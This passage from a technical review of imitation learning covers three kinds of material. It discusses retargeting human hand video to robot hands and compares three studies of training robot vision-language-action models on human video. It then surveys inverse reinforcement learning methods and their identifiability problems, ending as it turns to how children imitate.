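where $p_j$ is the position of the person's fingertip $j$ relative to her wrist, $f_j(q)$ is the position of the matching robot fingertip, and $\lambda$ allows for the difference in hand size. The angles must stay within the robot's limits. Zheng and colleagues use an optimisation of this general kind to convert the 21 points into angles for a robot hand with 22 joints.

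Engineers can also leave the joints out and describe both bodies by their wrists and fingertips. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, use

$$\Delta p_w(t) = R_{c,0}^{\top}\big(p_w(t) - p_w(0)\big), \qquad p_{f|w}(t) = R_w(t)^{\top}\big(p_f(t) - p_w(t)\big).$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_f$ are the positions of the wrist and a fingertip, and the matrices $R_{c,0}$ and $R_w$ give the orientations of the camera and the wrist. $\Delta p_w$ is how far the wrist has moved, as seen from the camera's initial position, and $p_{f|w}$ is the fingertip's position relative to the wrist. With orientations added, each hand has six poses of nine numbers, so two hands need 108 numbers per step. The robot still has to convert the fingertip positions into joint angles before it can move.

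How human movements are described affects how well the robot performs. Zheng and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on wrist movements alone, on wrists and fingertips, and on retargeted joint angles. With wrist movements alone, the robot did badly on every task and often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Adding fingertips helped on some tasks, but small errors in fingertip position often produced implausible joint angles. Retargeted joint angles gave the most consistent results.

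Some robots have only a simple gripper. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) define a single pose for the human hand from the palm, middle finger and ring finger, and treat it like the gripper's pose. They found it too difficult to estimate how far open a person's hand is while it handles an object, so their model learns when to open and close the gripper only from robot data.

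### Three studies of human video

All three groups trained vision-language-action models, which predict the robot's next movements from camera images and an instruction in words, but they asked different questions.

| | Kareer and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human video | 14 hours | 1,000 to 20,854 hours | About 18 to 1,850 hours |
| Robot data | Large pretraining set, plus tasks similar to the tests | Demonstrations of the test tasks, with or without 4 hours of other tasks | About 350 hours |
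| What varied | Diversity of the robot pretraining | Amount of human video | Amount of human video |
| Error in predicting actions | Not the main measure | On human video | On robot recordings |
| Test of performance | Real robots | Real robots | Simulated kitchen |

Kareer and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn something that only the human video contained. In one task, the robot data covered putting eggs into cartons, but only the human video showed people sorting eggs into two cartons by colour. They fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on equal parts of human video and the most similar robot data. Sorting accuracy rose from 57%, little better than chance, to 78%. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing unfamiliar objects from a table rose from 53% to 63%.

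They then repeated the experiment with models that had seen less varied robot data in pretraining. Adding human video did not help models with no robot pretraining or those pretrained on a quarter of the available combinations of scenes and tasks, but it clearly helped those pretrained on three quarters or all of them. Adding data from other kinds of robot increased the benefit further. On the egg task, more varied pretraining eventually stopped improving performance without human video, but it continued to increase what the robot learned from the video.

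Kareer and colleagues suggest that diverse pretraining leads the model to represent human and robot scenes in similar ways. When they plotted the model's internal representations, human and robot data formed separate groups without pretraining and overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse. The overlap fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a generally better model could produce both the overlap and the performance.

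Human video was nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the robot itself for the egg and dresser tasks, but clearly less useful for clearing the table. On that task, data from a different model of robot arm helped about as much as human video, so human video seems to work much like data from another robot with an unfamiliar body.

Zheng and colleagues relied on a far larger amount of human video. They trained in three stages:

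1. The model learns to predict wrist and hand movements in up to 20,854 hours of human video.
2. It trains on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and a robot performed in front of matching cameras. This stage uses about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings.
3. It trains on robot demonstrations of the task it will perform.

To measure the effect of the first stage, they varied the number of hours and skipped the second stage. The squared error in predicting movements in new human video followed

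$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

almost perfectly. They define $D$ as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative squared error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible, so $D$ is presumably in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling removes about 0.002. The line would reach zero at about three million hours, so it must flatten out before then.

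More human video improved the robot's performance as well as the model's predictions of human movements. The robot's average score for completing five tasks, measured after the third stage, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The tasks were difficult, and included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. Zheng and colleagues conclude that prediction error on human video is a good guide to robot performance. The two were correlated across the five amounts of video they tried, but almost any two quantities that improve with more data would be. A stronger test would compare models trained on equal amounts of different video.

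The second-stage recordings mattered most when robot demonstrations were scarce. In one experiment, the robot received one robot demonstration of a new task and 100 human demonstrations recorded with matching cameras. It folded a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrewed water bottles in 55%, with the same numbers of demonstrations for each bottle. The second stage had included similar movements but neither task. Models that had skipped either the large human data set or the second stage failed.

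Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and trained on 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of their human video. They tested a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which also predicts how the video will continue. They measured errors on robot recordings that the models had not seen, separately for each part of the movement. Going from 1% to 100% of the human video reduced the wrist position error by 20.2% and 18.8% for the two models on a real robot's recordings, and by 14.6% and 9.6% on simulated ones. The wrist orientation and fingertip errors did not fall consistently.

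One proposal is that tracking errors hide small movements more than large ones. If the software misjudges a hand's position by a centimetre, a 30-centimetre reach is still recognisable, but a finger movement of half a centimetre isn't. Under the same proposal, a small error during contact can change which part of a finger touches an object, and human and robot hands may need different adjustments to keep hold of it.

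After further training on the simulated kitchen, the vision-language-action model succeeded in 38.3% of trials with 1% of the human video and 43.8% with all of it. The world-action model's success rate rose from 39.6% to 45.4%. With 240 trials, these gains amount to 13 and 14 extra successes. By a simple estimate, chance alone would often change such a difference by four or five percentage points, so neither gain is convincing by itself. A real but modest benefit is more likely because both models improved and their prediction errors also fell.

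The variety of the human video mattered more than its quantity. Yuan and colleagues compared a mixture of sources with a similar number of hours from EgoDex, a dataset of tabletop tasks. Training on EgoDex alone made the error in wrist position 2.8 to 5.7 times as large.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies seem to disagree about whether human video is useful without robot pretraining. Kareer and colleagues found no benefit, while Zheng and colleagues, who had more than a thousand times as much human video, found a large one. The studies also used the video for different purposes. In the experiment that varied the number of hours, the robot later received demonstrations of the tasks it would perform, usually 100 of each, so the human video only had to prepare the model to learn from them. In the egg experiment, only the human video showed that the eggs should be sorted.

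The shirt and bottle experiment is a better comparison with the eggs, because people supplied nearly all the demonstrations of the new task. In that experiment, 20,000 hours of human video were not enough without the second stage. Both studies therefore suggest that a robot needs some link between human and robot movements before people can teach it a new task by video.

The two studies disagree about how much robot data it takes to form that link. Zheng and colleagues needed only 4 hours, but they matched the cameras and tasks carefully and also had the large human data set. Kareer and colleagues deliberately avoided such matching and needed a large and varied collection of robot data. Careful matching may be able to replace much of that variety, but neither study tested this. It would be useful to know because robot data are expensive.

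The results on fingers are harder to reconcile. Zheng and colleagues found that the robot did much worse when its human training data lacked finger movements, and that more human video improved its performance on tasks that need skilful fingers. Yuan and colleagues found that more human video did not reliably improve the prediction of finger movements. Both findings could be true if a moderate amount of finger data is useful but adding more helps little. The scores for the five tasks also include partial credit, such as 0.4 for picking up a pair of tongs, so a robot could score higher by moving its hand to the right place, even if its finger movements did not improve.

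The two groups also measured prediction differently. Zheng and colleagues report a single error for wrists and fingers together, which could fall even if the prediction of finger movements did not improve. They measured it on human video, and a model may get better at predicting human fingers without getting better at predicting a robot's. The amounts of video the two groups used also hardly overlap. Yuan and colleagues' largest set was slightly smaller than the 2,000-hour set with which Zheng and colleagues still saw overfitting, in which predictions on new video stop improving or get worse as training goes on. Finger movements might need more video than wrist movements before any improvement appears.

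The use of fingertips instead of joint angles probably doesn't explain the disappointing finger results, because fingertip errors cause trouble when the robot converts them into joint angles, and Yuan and colleagues measured the errors before that conversion. It would help to test the models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours on robot recordings and measure their finger errors separately. Until then, there is good evidence that human video teaches a robot where to move its hand, but weaker evidence that it teaches the robot what to do with its fingers.

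### What robot experience adds

Human video shows how the demonstrator moves, but not the corresponding movement for the robot. Retargeting estimates that movement from the geometry of the two bodies. Robot data record what the robot does and senses when it receives a command, including the effects of physical properties that geometry leaves out.

A robot's sensors measure its joint angles, which show how its arm is positioned even when the camera can't see it. Human video has no such readings, so Zheng and colleagues used a placeholder for them during the first stage of training. The model can learn to use real readings only from robot data.

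Robot data also show what a particular body can reach and hold. Zheng and colleagues tried their approach on a second robot, the Unitree G1, which has shorter arms and three-fingered hands with seven joints. The model had learned from human video to control a hand with 22 joints. When the second stage included some recordings from the G1, the robot did better on both test tasks than one trained on the G1's recordings without the human video. So the model had learned something general about handling objects, although it needed robot data to apply this to a different hand.

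For tasks like opening a jar, force is perhaps the most important information missing from video. A camera records that the person's fingertips stopped at the edge of the lid, but not how hard they pressed. A robot that moves its fingertips to exactly the same place touches the lid without gripping it. Many robot hands follow position commands and behave roughly like springs, so they press only when the commanded position is beyond the surface. With a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, a grip of 5 newtons requires a target 5 millimetres inside the lid. A person steering the robot by remote control keeps closing its hand until the lid turns, so a recording of her commands includes those extra 5 millimetres, which retargeted video lacks however accurately the software tracks the fingers.

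## Inferring the goal behind the behaviour

A robot that copies a video of someone opening a jar doesn't know how hard to grip. If it knew that the lid has to come off and the jar has to stay in one piece, it could try a light grip, notice that the lid hasn't moved, and press harder. It could also turn its wrist further than a person can. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to give the imitator such a goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns reward, while the inverse problem starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The imitator then pursues the inferred reward with its own actions, by planning or by practice. (Infants also seem to infer goals from what adults do.)

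Inferring the demonstrator's goal can help even where perfect copying fails. In the desk example, the imitator never read the note that named the drawer, because the demonstrator already knew which drawer to open. An imitator that had inferred the goal "get the key quickly" could work out that reading the note is worth the time. But to infer that goal, it would have to allow for what the demonstrator knew. If it assumed he knew no more than it does, his walk straight to the seventh drawer would suggest that he preferred that drawer.

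Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give motorway driving as an example. Following a recorded path wouldn't work because the traffic is different each time. They can both drive, but doubt they could write down a reward function that weighs speed against following distance, lane changes and much else.

### Too many rewards fit

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose that each state $s$ has a reward $R(s)$, that $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and that the demonstrator always acts in the best possible way. Write $a_1$ for the action he takes in each state, $P_a$ for the table of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from one state to another, and $V$ for the values of the states if he continues to act as he does. No other action may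 then lead to better states on average. Lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the Bellman equations:

$$P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V \quad \text{for every other action } a, \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

If a person in a hall always goes to the kitchen instead of the bedroom and stays there, that behaviour is optimal as long as the kitchen's reward is at least as high as the bedroom's. Rewards of 10 and −10 meet this condition, as do 5 and 4.9, or 0 and 0. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it can't be used to predict what the person will do.

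Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and they deal with it by preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. One version of their method maximises

$$\sum_s \Big[Q(s,a_1) - \max_{a \ne a_1} Q(s,a)\Big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|, \qquad |R(s)| \le R_{\max},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is again the total reward to expect if the demonstrator takes over after action $a$. The second term favours reward functions that are zero in most states. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. If $R_{\max}$ is 10, a small penalty $\lambda$ gives the kitchen 10 points and the bedroom −10, while a large one gives both of them zero. The demonstrations determine only the order of the two rooms, and the engineer's choice of $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda$ determines the rest. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe the original algorithm as impractical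 but an important first step.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng avoid the ambiguity by not trying to recover the true reward. They assume that it is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state, such as whether the car is in the right lane. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of these numbers,

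$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big],$$

and the value of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the imitator's feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, and the weights have length at most 1, then

$$\big|\,w \cdot \mu(\pi_{\text{imitator}}) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_{\text{demonstrator}})\,\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

The imitation gap is therefore small whatever the weights are. To find such a policy, the algorithm alternates between guessing the reward and optimising it:

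1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

The result is a collection of policies, from which an engineer can pick one by hand. Alternatively, the imitator can choose one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring its average features close to the demonstrator's. This average can be misleading if the features are poor. If speed is the only feature, an imitator that drives at 30 on half of days and 70 on the rest matches the average of a demonstrator who always drives at 50. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features can't express the true reward exactly, the extra loss is at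 most proportional to the largest error in approximating that reward.

The number of demonstrations that guarantees this result, with probability $1-\delta$, doesn't depend on the number of states. With $k$ features it is

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With 15 features, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence that the loss is at most a tenth of the largest possible total. In practice, far fewer can be enough. Abbeel and Ng taught a simulated car five driving styles, each from a single two-minute demonstration. The car went faster than all the other traffic and had to change lanes or leave the road to avoid collisions. After 30 iterations, they inspected the policies and picked one. The table shows how often the car was in collision and the weight given to collisions in the reward function behind the chosen policy.

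| Style | Demonstrator's collisions | Imitator's collisions | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Drive beside the road, return to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | +0.009 |

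The last two demonstrators collided equally often, one on purpose and the other because he never moved out of the way. The inferred weight on collisions is clearly positive for the first but near zero for the second, who has a large weight (+0.813) on the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees only the performance, not the weights, so sensible weights are encouraging but not assured.

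### Maximum-entropy inference

Real demonstrators are inconsistent, and no single reward function makes inconsistent behaviour strictly better than every alternative. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore model a probability for each possible path. Many distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations. They choose the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that is otherwise as undecided as possible. When actions have predictable results, it has the form

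$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ is the sum of the features along it, $\theta$ is the list of reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$, about 2.7.

Training chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log probability is simply a difference between two averages:

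$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta .$$

The first average, $\tilde f$, comes from the demonstrations, and the second is the model's prediction. If taxi drivers drive more miles on motorways than the model predicts, training raises the weight on motorways. Training stops when the two averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed and the direction of turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from the starting point and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real one, compared with 72.4% for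 a model that always predicted the fastest route. At least 90% of the distance matched on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest-route model. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route thus predicts much of their behaviour, but inferring their preferences makes the predictions more accurate.

They also compared the model with one that applies the exponential rule to each decision separately. Suppose a driver can take one road straight to his destination, or another that later splits into two, and all three routes are equally good. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The decision-by-decision model gives the direct road one half and the other two routes a quarter each. So if a driver uses all three equally often, the second model will infer that he mildly dislikes the direct road. The inferred reward therefore depends on what we assume about how people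 choose.

### Reward and rationality

Suppose a demonstrator takes the left of two routes 73% of the time. If he chooses in proportion to the exponential of the reward, then

$$\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = e^{R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}}}, \qquad R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}} = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.$$

This assumes a particular degree of rationality. A more general rule uses $e^{\beta R}$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably he chooses what he prefers. At $\beta = 0$ he picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows he almost always takes the better route. The data then give only the product

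$$\beta\,(R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}}) \approx 1.$$

He may be a fairly careful driver with a mild preference ($\beta = 1$, difference 1) or a very careless one with a strong preference ($\beta = 0.1$, difference 10). He may even prefer the right and usually choose wrongly ($\beta = -1$, difference −1). More observations will make the 73% figure more precise but won't separate $\beta$ from the difference.

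For many purposes this doesn't matter, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The scale matters when the imitator has to weigh the inferred reward against something measured separately. Suppose a robot infers that the left route has a higher reward than the right, but its owner assigns a 3-point penalty to the wear caused by driving on the left. The robot should take the right route if the difference in inferred reward is 1 and the left if it is 10. The scale also matters if $\beta$ varies. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two routes by day and two others at night, and picks his favourite 73% of the time in each case. If his $\beta$ is 1 by day but 0.2 at night because he is tired, his night-time preference is five times as strong as his daytime one, but an observer who assumes a constant $\beta$ will consider them equal.

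### Constants and shaping

Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the task always has the same length. If the imitator can decide when to finish, the constant can change the best policy. For example, a robot that receives 10 points for delivering a cup and an extra point for every second on the way can earn more by taking a longer route.

A larger family of equivalent rewards comes from potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Give each state any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add

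$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the potentials at the start and the end.

A man can walk home through the park or through the town. One reward function gives him 10 points for arriving home and nothing on the way. Another gives 6 points for entering the park and 4 for getting home from it, or 2 for entering the town and 8 for getting home from there. Every complete walk earns 10 points under both, so an observer can't tell from his behaviour whether he likes the park. But a robot with only enough battery for half the journey would go to the park under the second reward function, while under the first it would have no reason to prefer either route.

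The cancellation also requires the imitator to use the discount factor the observer assumed. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the hall has a potential of 0, and the bedroom has a potential of −10. Shaping takes away 9 points for entering the bedroom and gives 10 for leaving it. With the discount, a round trip earns $-9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. An imitator that doesn't discount earns 1 point per round trip, so it could gain points indefinitely by walking back and forth.

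In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh distinguish between ambiguities that come from writing the same preferences in different ways and those that arise because the observer has seen too little. Observing the demonstrator in another environment can resolve the second kind. Watching a driver on a street with a speed limit but no houses, for instance, would show whether the driver slows down to obey the limit or to look for a house number. When the observer can choose the environments, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required. In a simple maze, their method clearly outperformed methods that used demonstrations from a single environment.

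Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that if a demonstrator follows the exponential rule, we can resolve the ambiguity by observing them act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which we can recover the reward, up to an additive constant, from two or more such demonstrators who share it but face different dynamics. An imitator could then use the reward in any other environment where it applies. But the paper acknowledges that real people don't follow this idealised model.

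### Telling goals from mistakes

Inferring a person's goals is much harder if we don't know how they turn goals into actions. A commuter who misses the same bus most mornings may want to catch it but misjudge the time, or he may like waiting at the stop. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner", written $p$, for the process that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$. The planner includes all of a person's skill, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

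Without further assumptions, this is impossible. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns one into the other, namely the planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is. Scientists usually respond to too many explanations by preferring the simplest, so one might hope that the simplest pair of planner and reward would be the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and give three absurd pairs that always fit:

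- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces $\pi$ regardless.
- The reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes whatever earns the most immediately.
- The reward is −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes whatever earns the least.

Any pair that fits can generate $\pi$, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Each absurd pair needs only a program for $\pi$ and a few extra lines, so the absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit. A similar argument shows that any sensible pair $(p, R)$ has a reversed pair $(-p, -R)$ that fits equally well and is about as simple. In the reversed pair, the person wants the opposite and is as bad at getting it as the person in the sensible pair is good at getting what they want. Acting on the wrong pair could do great harm, since for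 any policy the imitator adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

"About as simple" means that the lengths differ by at most a constant number of bits. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a ten-bit difference would change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that such a prior would give the pairs similar probabilities. But we have no reason to expect the difference to favour the true pair. For the reversed pair, "take the lowest" is as short an instruction as "take the highest".

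Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones. One reason they give is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are rational, both between cultures and within them, so a description of someone's errors must contain information that his behaviour doesn't. The conjecture is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can write down the sensible pair and measure its complexity. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because simplicity would not pick out the sensible pair even if it were as short as the absurd ones.

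Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't solve this problem. The results on several environments assume a known planner, such as a perfect one or one that follows the exponential rule. If the planner is unknown, the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour in every environment, so no experiment on behaviour can rule it out. The pair with zero reward can't be ruled out either. Its planner must produce the right behaviour in every environment, but the planner's program can contain the true planner and the true reward as hidden parts, which makes it only slightly longer than the true pair.

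The more promising reply is to assume something about how people err. Assuming that a person gets what he wants more often than by chance is enough to rule out the reversed explanation of the two routes. With stronger assumptions, we can infer more. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or overweighting the near future. Another approach starts with a planner that follows the exponential rule and adjusts it to fit systematic errors.

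These replies give up the theorem's premise that only simplicity separates the candidates, so they don't refute it. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend giving up that premise. They call the extra beliefs normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and where they went wrong. The theorem is best read as a warning that these assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the recordings. It doesn't show that many assumptions are needed or that they are hard to find.

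### When the assumed demonstrator is wrong

Any assumption about how people err will be only roughly correct, so it matters how much a slightly wrong assumption distorts the inferred reward. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study this in several papers. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes the three standard models, in which the demonstrator is perfect, follows the exponential rule, or maximises entropy, and works out which departures from each model still allow sound conclusions about the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

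Some mistakes are harmless. If an observer assumes a $\beta$ of 1 when the true value is 2, it doubles every reward difference but keeps them in the right order. A mistake about the discount factor can reverse the order. Suppose a man chooses between a café one step away, which is worth 4 points to him, and one two steps away, which is worth 6. His discount factor is 0.5, so he values the near café at $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ and the far one at $0.25 \times 6 = 1.5$. Under the exponential rule with $\beta = 1$, he goes to the near one 62% of the time. An observer who knows that the near café is worth 4 points, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, solves

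$$0.9 \times 4 - 0.81\,R_{\text{far}} = 0.5$$

and finds that the far café is worth about 3.8. A robot that fetched his coffee from whichever café had the higher inferred reward would choose the one he likes less.

False beliefs cause similar trouble. A driver who hasn't heard that a bridge has reopened may take the detour on 27 mornings out of 30. An observer using the exponential rule, which treats his errors as independent slips, would infer that he prefers the detour by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ points. More mornings like these only strengthen the wrong conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that, in general, repeated errors of the same kind mislead methods that assume errors are random. As in the desk example, the observer needs to know what the demonstrator believed as well as what he did.

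### Adversarial imitation

If the goal is so hard to identify, an imitator that will act in the same environment as the demonstrator may do better without it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show what inverse reinforcement learning achieves there. Their central quantity is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

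$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

Suppose an imitator infers a reward function without any restriction on its form and then finds the best policy for it, with a preference for high entropy. Ho and Ermon prove that this policy has exactly the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator's. Since only one policy has a given occupancy measure, the imitator has recovered the demonstrator's policy, which it could have done by matching the occupancy measure directly, without inferring a reward function.

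In their method, GAIL, the policy trains against a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $C(s,a)$ that a given pair of state and action came from the imitator instead of the demonstrator. Training looks for

$$\min_\pi \max_C \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log C(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}}\big[\log(1 - C(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. Each round has three steps. The imitator acts in the environment, the discriminator learns to tell its behaviour from the recordings, and the policy changes so as to reduce $\log C(s,a)$, which serves as a cost.

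For a given policy, the best discriminator is $C = \rho_{\text{imitator}} / (\rho_{\text{imitator}} + \rho_{\text{demonstrator}})$. If the demonstrator spends 3% of the time on some state-action pair and the imitator only 1%, $C$ is 0.25 and the cost is $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.4$, so the policy learns to visit that pair more often. Once both spend 3% of the time there, $C$ is 0.5 and the cost rises to about −0.7.

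Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trained policies as the demonstrators. On the larger tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest task, a three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the demonstrator, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the environment as it took to train the demonstrators from the true reward.

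When GAIL succeeds, its cost function contains no goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the discriminator ends up at 0.5 in all cases, and a cost that is the same everywhere gives no guidance. Suppose a robot has learned to carry cups through the left door, and someone locks that door. The discriminator can't guide the robot to the door on the right, because neither the robot nor the demonstrator ever went there, so training left the discriminator's output there more or less arbitrary. A reward for delivering cups would still apply.

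A later variant by Fu and colleagues is designed to keep such a reward. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) reports that this variant can recover reward functions that remain useful when the dynamics change. The variant divides the discriminator's score into a reward and a separate potential-based shaping term, so that the reward doesn't have to encode facts about the original environment. This addresses shaping, but the method still assumes that the demonstrator chooses by the exponential rule.

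### Rewards for language models

Developers usually obtain rewards for language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning lets them use demonstrations instead, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys such work. According to *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), inverse reinforcement learning can also help to probe the opaque reward functions that developers learn from preferences, by reconstructing the objectives implicit in behaviour.

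The maximum-entropy formula shows what answers written by people can reveal. If $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a complete response, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad r(x,y) = \log P(y \mid x) + \log Z(x).$$

Without a restriction on $r$, the inferred reward only measures how common each response is, plus a constant for each prompt. Maximising this reward can produce worse answers than imitation. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, in five equally common wordings, and otherwise give the same wrong answer in the same words. Each correct wording appears 12% of the time and the wrong answer appears 40% of the time, so the wrong answer has the highest reward. A model that imitates these people is wrong 40% of the time, while one that maximises the inferred reward is always wrong.

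Restricting the reward can reverse this. Suppose there are 100 possible responses, of which five are correct, and the reward may depend only on whether the response is correct. To match the 60% of correct answers, correct responses need a reward that is higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.6/5}{0.4/95} \approx 3.35,$$

and a model that maximises this reward answers correctly if it can recognise a correct answer. The improvement comes from the restriction, which is an assumption about what the writers were trying to do. It doesn't supply the facts that the writers knew and the model lacks.

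*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to supply the restriction. It searches for a reward function written as computer code. The language model proposes programs that should explain the demonstrations, and an evolutionary search keeps and modifies the better ones. The paper tests this method on simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions (BabyAI) and tasks in Android apps (AndroidWorld). It reports accurate rewards, and policies that perform strongly compared with both other imitation methods and reinforcement learning from the true reward.

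A preference for short programs would not by itself overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. But a person can read the code, and would reject a program that gives a point for whatever the demonstrator did. The language model may also favour sensible goals from the start, because it has learned from text in which people explain one another's behaviour. It could then supply the shared assumptions that recordings lack, although those assumptions could be wrong. The benchmarks can't fully test this, because their demonstrators pursue goals that somebody has already written down as a reward or a success test.

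## How children and other animals come to perform what they observe

Children learn to copy other people's movements and to work out what other people want without anyone designing a method for them. Psychologists have asked how a child matches a movement she sees to one she can make. Engineers face the same problem, called the correspondence problem, when a robot watches a person. Psychologists have also asked whether the child copies the movement, its result or its purpose.

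OECS, an online encyclopaedia of cognitive science, explains that some movements are much easier to match than others. A child can copy an "okay" sign by trial and error, watching her own fingers and adjusting them until they look like the other person's. She can't do this with a frown, because she can see the other person's face but only feel her own.

### Innate matching and learned associations

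Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore have argued since the 1970s that infants are born able to compare what they see with what they feel. Meltzoff and Moore (1997), in *Explaining Facial Imitation*, describe the process roughly as follows:

1. The infant sees an adult put out his tongue and identifies the corresponding part of her own body. Newborns often stop moving other parts and wiggle the tongue before they put it out.
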